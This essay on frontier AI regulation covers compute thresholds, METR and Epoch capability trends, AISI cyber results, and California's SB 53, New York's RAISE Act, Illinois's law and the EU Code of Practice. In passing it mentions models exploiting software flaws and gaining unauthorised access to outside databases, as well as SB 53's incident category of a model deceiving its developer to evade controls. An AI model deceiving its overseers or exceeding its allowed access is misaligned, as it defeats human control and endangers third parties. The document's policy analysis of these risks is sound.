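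Periodic revision lets a law keep up with better methods. The Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds to reflect improvements in algorithms and hardware, whereas California's SB 53, according to Maldonado, requires only a yearly reassessment. But regulators have reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant for a few exceptional models. Kaplan's figures are a reason to lower it, and no single threshold can both exclude large models that are no longer exceptional and include small ones that are.

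Designation by capability avoids this problem, because a regulator can designate R1 or a distilled student regardless of how much compute its training used. Ord notes that the AI Act allows this and SB 53 does not. Testers would have to assume a substantial inference budget, or they would understate the capabilities of the models that the compute count had missed. The regulator also has to know which models to test, and Caputo doubted that the EU's AI Office had the resources to examine every plausible candidate.

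Much also depends on the standard for designation. Maldonado wants a definition tied to the most advanced models of the day, like the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. R1 would have had a good chance of meeting that standard in January 2025. Two years later it would not, even though its weights are still available and people can now run them with better scaffolds and more inference. A model that met a fixed standard, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, would continue to meet it as newer models appeared.

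## Steady capability trends as a reply to claims of surprise

Regulators would depend less on compute counts if they could forecast abilities directly. On several measures, the abilities of the best models have risen fairly smoothly, even as developers moved from larger pretraining runs to reasoning training and agents. This suggests, in reply to the capability-surprise argument, that work after pretraining speeds up progress but need not surprise anyone who watches the trend. A government could estimate when models will reach a worrying level and have rules, testers and defences ready by then.

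Someone who makes this reply can accept that dangerous abilities rise after pretraining, but disputes the claim that nobody can reliably foresee by how much. Averages should be steadier than their parts, because a score that covers hundreds of tasks and several companies moves only a little when one training run fails or one trick works unusually well. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* draws lessons for forward-looking AI policy from the best-known of these trend curves, METR's chart of time horizons.

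### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR builds the chart in four steps, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
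3. METR fits a curve for that agent, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
4. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

The curve in step 3 is logistic. One way to write it is

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. Suppose M's coding agent has a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1. It then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

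The trend in step 4 has the form *h = h₀ × 2^(T/D)*, where *h₀* is the horizon at the start, *T* is the time since then and *D* is the doubling time. In March 2025 METR also tried a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but the exponential fitted much better than either.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the code, like a newly hired contractor, so an employee who knew the project would often need less time.

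### From seven months to 3.6 months

METR found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that METR now finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This raises annual growth from about 3.3 times to about ten times. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

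Extending the seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. But some forecasters saw a doubling time nearer four months in the models of 2024 and early 2025, and extending that gives almost exactly 27 hours. The match is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, the gap between the two forecasts shows that extending a trend depends on how far back the line starts, and the data may not settle that choice.

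Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The longer trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

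The November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast that Cotra had abandoned. It isn't a clean test of that forecast or of the 100-hour guess, because the guess was for tasks like METR's old ones and Cotra doubted that anyone could measure horizons that long. METR's page already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 13 months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time.

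The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. The post could not rule out that the human times for harder tasks came from stronger professionals, which would affect the doubling time.

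Changing the tasks matters more. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks were better, with no new model involved. The estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

Time-horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it finds that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of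 human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the horizon can double steadily while the underlying ability improves unevenly, or grow unevenly while the ability improves steadily.

### Whether reasoning models broke the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it scaled to match the ECI. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

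*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method can compare two models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough through other models. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record and above the earlier trend. That was five points higher than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a gain that would take about four months at the trend rate. Projecting 14 points a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025 gives about 167 for November 2026. That projection would have been six or seven points too low after 15 months, a fairly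 small error that would not have disrupted many plans.

But the 14-point trend starts in the month OpenAI released o1, and the two are connected. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, the mathematics index and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest (on a logarithmic scale for METR's horizons). Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep.

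The arrival of reasoning models shows up as a break in the trend. A straight line has fit well since then, which counts in favour of the reply that capabilities grow steadily. But a forecaster in August 2024 could not have drawn the steeper line, because no company had released a reasoning model. Epoch AI scored its curves when it already knew which models belonged on which line.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had few early results to compare with. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning has not targeted. The measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

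The break was also smaller than some specialists had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonably strong arguments that much larger reinforcement-learning runs would take METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the reply, because extrapolating the trend worked better here than reasoning about what a new method should do.

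An average across companies can also make separate jumps look like one smooth line. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI by company. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by about the same factor of two. The writer suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training, about a year apart.

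METR explained Anthropic's speed-up differently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both explanations fit the same points on the chart, but a one-time boost would leave a new steady slope, while AI that speeds up its own development would make the slope steeper again.

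In 2026 something close to the opposite of the o1 episode happened. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models' pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code base had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. One undramatic explanation, from a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the improvements from that period arrived together.

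The ECI and METR's own capability index showed no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the pretrained model barely changes. This is a hypothesis, and METR labels such notes as less reviewed than its reports. If it is right, progress in pretraining and progress in using additional output have so far roughly offset each other in the average. That supports the reply that capability trends are steady, although nobody has given a reason why this must continue.

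### The UK cyber trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's method to hacking, an ability that worries governments. In its tasks, an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI called this an upper bound on the doubling time and asked readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

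By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, both did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a still faster trend.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings. A planner starting from that estimate would have expected an eight-hour horizon around the end of 2028 at the November rate, or in August 2027 at the February rate. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and Sonnet 4.5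 may not have been the strongest model at hacking when it was released. Even so, both rates would have put the eight-hour horizon more than a year too late.

The first revision was partly due to the choice of period. The eight-month figure described progress from early 2023 to mid-2025, while the 4.7-month figure started with the first reasoning models in late 2024. AISI found that the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This showed that the estimate didn't depend heavily on any single past model, but it didn't predict the results of the next two. The slopes also depend on how many tokens testers allow per task, which AISI capped at 2.5 million.

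The estimates of the doubling time, in the order in which people made them, are:

| Date of estimate | Source and tasks | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR, software | 2019 to March 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt, METR's tasks | 2025 | about 4.4 months |
| November 2025 | AISI, cyber | early 2023 to mid-2025 | about 8 months |
| January 2026 | METR, larger set of software tasks | since 2023 | about 4.3 months |
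| February 2026 | AISI, cyber | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues, new and harder tasks | current trend | about 3.6 months |

The trend is still useful for forecasting, even though people keep revising its slope. Every estimate implied that horizons would at least double within a year, and they did. How much the revisions matter depends on how far ahead one looks. If a planner assumes an eight-month doubling time and the true figure is 4.7 months, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.4 after six months and by more than 4 after two years. A testing institute that decides each quarter what to build next can tolerate the smaller error, but a legislature that passes a law now and expects it to fit the models of two years later faces the larger one.

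Both organisations have revised their estimates of the recent pace of progress upwards. A cautious government would therefore treat the date a trend predicts for a level of ability as the latest likely date, with a real chance that the ability arrives much sooner. However, two years of revisions are not enough to show that the next one will also be upwards.

### Average levels, dangerous abilities and single models

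A forecast could predict the average level of the best models, when a model will first acquire a particular dangerous ability, or what a specific model can do. The trends support these three kinds of forecast to very different degrees.

Steady trends do best on the average level of capability, at least for software, mathematics and some kinds of hacking, and over periods of up to about a year. But it is unclear what that average measures. In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but ten more points need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. A straight line on the ECI therefore can't show by itself that ability is growing steadily. Fithian's flat stretch in METR's data is an example of this problem.

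Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more practical complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap would not much surprise METR, which describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real work and had found that agents do worse on messy ones. The gap matters a lot for job forecasts, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal who can try a hundred targets does not need to succeed 80% of the time.

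To predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, a forecaster also has to know what level on the curve it corresponds to, and usually nobody does. If experts can't say whether real danger begins at eight-hour hacking tasks or at 64-hour ones, the forecast is uncertain by three doublings of task length, or about 11 months at METR's current rate. This adds to the uncertainty about the slope. AISI says explicitly that its evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how the measured skills would work against defended systems.

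This reply works best for cyber capabilities, because the test tasks resemble the attacks people fear. There is no comparable trend for help with biological weapons, and o1 showed that general science scores track it only loosely. Abilities that need judgment are also hard to predict from trends. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). No one would have predicted that from a 27-hour time horizon on checkable software tasks.

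Elicitation adds another difficulty, because a dangerous ability becomes available on at least two dates, first to people who work hard on their scaffold and later to everybody else.

The trends are least useful for predicting what a particular model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have about the same ECI score, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Even a model's own time horizon omits most of the detail. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon summarizes this record accurately, but it would not help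 predict which third a given task falls into.

Two versions of one model can also differ in capability. AISI first tested an early checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a small company network, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

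The reply therefore succeeds against the broad claim that nobody can see rapid progress coming. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that requires a developer to test M before release, because the rule is meant to find out what M in particular can do. Testers can use a trend to estimate roughly how hard their tasks will need to be. In mid-2025 models could complete cyber tasks of a little over an hour, and AISI's longest task was 12 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would have outgrown the suite in about 17 months, but they did so in about a year.

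## From licensing models to transparency and incident duties for developers

A clean test result for M can go out of date when somebody improves its scaffold, so some researchers proposed attaching legal duties to the company that made M. The company would keep those duties however often it changed its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) made a detailed case for this. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it on 7 July 2025. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dean Ball had argued after o1's release that the era of regulating only the largest models was over, and he had joined the White House's science and technology office by the time the paper was published.

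### The argument for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample trigger under which a law would cover anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The figure was illustrative, and they noted that a legislature could count spending on computing alone. They thought five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems.

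A company's total spending doesn't depend on which technique it favours. If M's developer moves half its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its legal position under a spending threshold stays the same, but its next model could fall below a compute threshold.

Their case against compute thresholds rests partly, as Ball's had in 2024, on small reasoning models such as o1-mini, which a threshold would probably miss. They add that post-training had made the count harder to define, because its share of training compute had grown from about 1% to between 10 and 20%, by industry observers' estimates. A legislature that counts compute therefore has to settle questions such as these:

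- Does the compute that generates synthetic training data count?
- Does a failed experiment count if it added nothing to the model's abilities?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, does a smaller model built on that design inherit its status?

Each question has several reasonable answers. States might choose different ones, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

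A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but Ball and Ramakrishnan rejected that too. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A company would also have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brought it under the law.

Post-training and scaffolds also make it hard to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold their existing models. Requiring a full disclosure for every small change would be unworkable, and a general definition of a major change could miss an important one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a covered company regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. The company would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability,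 whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

This would help with M, which failed a hacking test in March and could pass it in September with a better scaffold. If the developer had built the scaffold or noticed its effect, the change would appear in the next regular report, and nobody would have to decide whether M was now a different model.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with one very capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone even though the two are dangerous together.

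They compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve individual products because what a company does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had used the medicine comparison in 2023 for a licence to deploy a model. The bank is the better comparison for a model that customers reach through its developer's servers. Neither comparison fits published weights well, because they leave the developer's control, as a medicine does, but other people can keep improving them.

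Ball had earlier preferred to regulate what people do with AI, but the 2025 paper is more sceptical of that approach. Its main example is House Bill 1709, a Texas proposal that would have required impact assessments when AI materially affected people's access to jobs or services. On a literal reading, a small business might have needed one to advertise a job on social media. Rules on use also work badly when a model deceives its user, because the user is poorly placed to notice.

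### Small companies and published weights

The most serious objection is that a spending trigger misses dangerous models from small companies. Distillation makes such models easier to build. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* cites DistilBERT, a student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT is an old and simple language model, so its results are weak evidence about weapons skills, but a company with far less than $1 billion could use the same method.

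Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They expect the leading companies would still need special rules, because the newest systems will bring new risks, but they admit they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing or using capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

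This is a large concession because the revised capability-surprise argument implies that enhancements will keep raising what older and smaller models can do. A company-based rule covers the organisations likely to reach a dangerous level of capability first and gives governments some warning, but it does much less about organisations that reach the same level two years later.

Published weights raise a similar difficulty. After release, the developer may never learn what other people have done to its model, and those people spend too little to be covered themselves. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed a small part of this problem in the memo approving the state's frontier AI law, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The memo allows a developer's incident report to describe the limits of what the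 developer knows if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This is fair to the developer, but the state may learn very little.

Evasion seems easier to handle. A company could split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

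### From the California Report to SB 53

California was already moving towards duties on companies. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an expert group called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state released it on 17 June 2025, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The report drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, and summed up its principles as "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies have ways to check it.

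The result was the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. In its opening findings, the Legislature credits the working group with recommending "sound principles" and presents public information, whistleblower protection and incident reports as the main tools. Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that in his signing statement he offered the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

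SB 53 does not require developers to get a licence, and it does not ban them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The idea that developers should take due care appears in its findings but is not an enforceable duty.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

The law combines a threshold based on the model with one based on the developer. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan had discussed a similar combination as a sensible intermediate step, with developers subject to wider duties if they had one large model.

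The compute figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. M took 6×10^24 operations to pretrain, so its developer could add 9.4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, nearly 16 times the pretraining compute, before M crossed the threshold. Inference by customers does not count, and the text does not mention the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. Someone who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with little compute is not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute that person used.

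Most of the duties SB 53 places on a large developer apply only to its models above 10^26 operations, so the law depends less on who the developer is than it first appears. For example, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and most of its 2026 models were below it, according to Jared Kaplan's figures. The law encourages incident reports about smaller models but does not require them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular report would have covered all of the company's models and systems.

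For models above the threshold, the main duties are:

- **A published framework.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a document covering ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must review the document every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
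- **A transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part played by outside evaluators.
- **Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
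- **Whistleblower protection.** A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

Large developers also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The whistleblower rules are the part of the law that depends most on the developer rather than the model, because they protect reports about any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold.

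A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. The risk from an agent built on a covered model can therefore fall within the definition even if someone other than the developer wrote the scaffold.

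### Testing and retesting under SB 53

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how the assessments affect its decision to deploy a model. The developer must then do what it described or pay up to $1 million per violation. The law does not directly order testing before release, but the state's attorney general can enforce a developer's own commitment to test.

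This arrangement can adapt to new techniques more easily than a fixed testing rule can. A developer could promise in its framework to retest a model whenever a better scaffold appears or whenever customers receive ten times as much inference, and it would then be bound by that promise. But a developer can also promise little, and it uses its own framework to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

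Incident reporting covers less of this problem than one might expect. The findings say that prompt reports would help the state respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Yet three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- theft, unauthorised access to or modification of weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
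- loss of control that causes death or injury

In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Suppose M had crossed the threshold, and its developer learned in September that a customer's scaffold let M break into computer networks. If nobody had been hurt and M had deceived no one, SB 53 would not require an incident report. The developer might have to reassess M, but only if its own framework provided for that. The incident duty mainly covers things that have already gone wrong, but a regulator benefits most from learning about a capability surprise before then.

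### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling it back after lobbying by the technology industry, then signed the original bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Much of the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law.

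Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect created a national standard, because leading developers offer their models everywhere.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
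|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model above 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers, with practices described "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | When deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
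| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a fee |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
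| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

New York's registration duty is the closest of these to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and officials do not have to decide whether a model is safe. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could in principle ask for information about capabilities discovered after release.

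The yearly audit is Illinois's main addition. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor examines whether the developer followed the law, including its own framework, so one with a weak framework could still pass. The audit makes it harder for a developer to publish a demanding framework and then ignore it.

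California's SB 53 already contains an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine also describes these features of Illinois's law as going beyond California.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to avoid writing a list of tests into a statute, but less reason to keep a fixed compute figure, which is also a detailed rule that technical change can overtake.

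### The European version

The EU kept the model as its unit of regulation but extended the duties beyond release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (10 July 2025) sets out how signatories can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of its working groups, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 white paper, was vice-chair of another.

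A signatory must go through the Code's risk process before it makes a major deployment decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of releasing a new model in the EU and significantly updating an existing one. Before a model goes on the market, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks it has identified and analysed, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company must also assess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it.

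The framework must also specify in advance what will trigger an evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies should update the framework after new risks, incidents or significant changes in "the model or its environment". New tools could reasonably count as a change in M's environment even if M's weights stay the same. This fits the revised argument better than SB 53's incident duty, because a change in circumstances can prompt a reassessment before anyone is harmed.

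Companies have had to meet these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market or impose fines under the AI Act until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger companies.

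The Commission's power to evaluate a model also matters for verification. The American state laws depend largely on reports from companies, employees and, in Illinois, auditors, whereas the Commission can examine a model after release and may find an ability its provider missed. How often it can do so will depend on staff, time and access to good scaffolds.

### SB 53's first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a review of California's SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). It describes the law as a way to avoid choosing between acting too early, which may lock in bad policies, and waiting for proof, which may let the harm come first. The law is supposed to produce evidence that later laws can use.

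SB 53's clearest result so far is that New York and Illinois adopted similar regulatory frameworks. It is harder to say what the public has learned about AI from the duties. Published safety frameworks are weak evidence of the law's effect because, according to its own findings, the major developers had already adopted such documents voluntarily. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Until then, the public has no official count from which to judge whether the reports contain anything new.

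Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step, but they say California still needs better capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. The concern about missing information seems well founded. During the year, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under the statute's definition, such a break-in need not be a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt, the damage is limited and the model has not deceived its developer.

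Several contributors to the review have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Michael Chen works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Marta Ziosi was also a working-group vice-chair for the EU Code. They know the subject well but are not detached judges of whether this approach works.

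### Technical reasons and political ones

The statutes offer little evidence that legislators shifted their focus to companies because they had read about o1 and concluded that compute thresholds no longer worked. SB 53's findings mention rapid progress, advances in capabilities and the need to follow the frontier. They do not mention reasoning models, scaffolds or inference, and the law keeps the 10^26 figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised. Their paper came out less than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It could have influenced the final text, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

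The legislature's stated reason for focusing on large companies was simpler. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also admitted that smaller companies' models might become catastrophically dangerous in future, and that California might then need another law.

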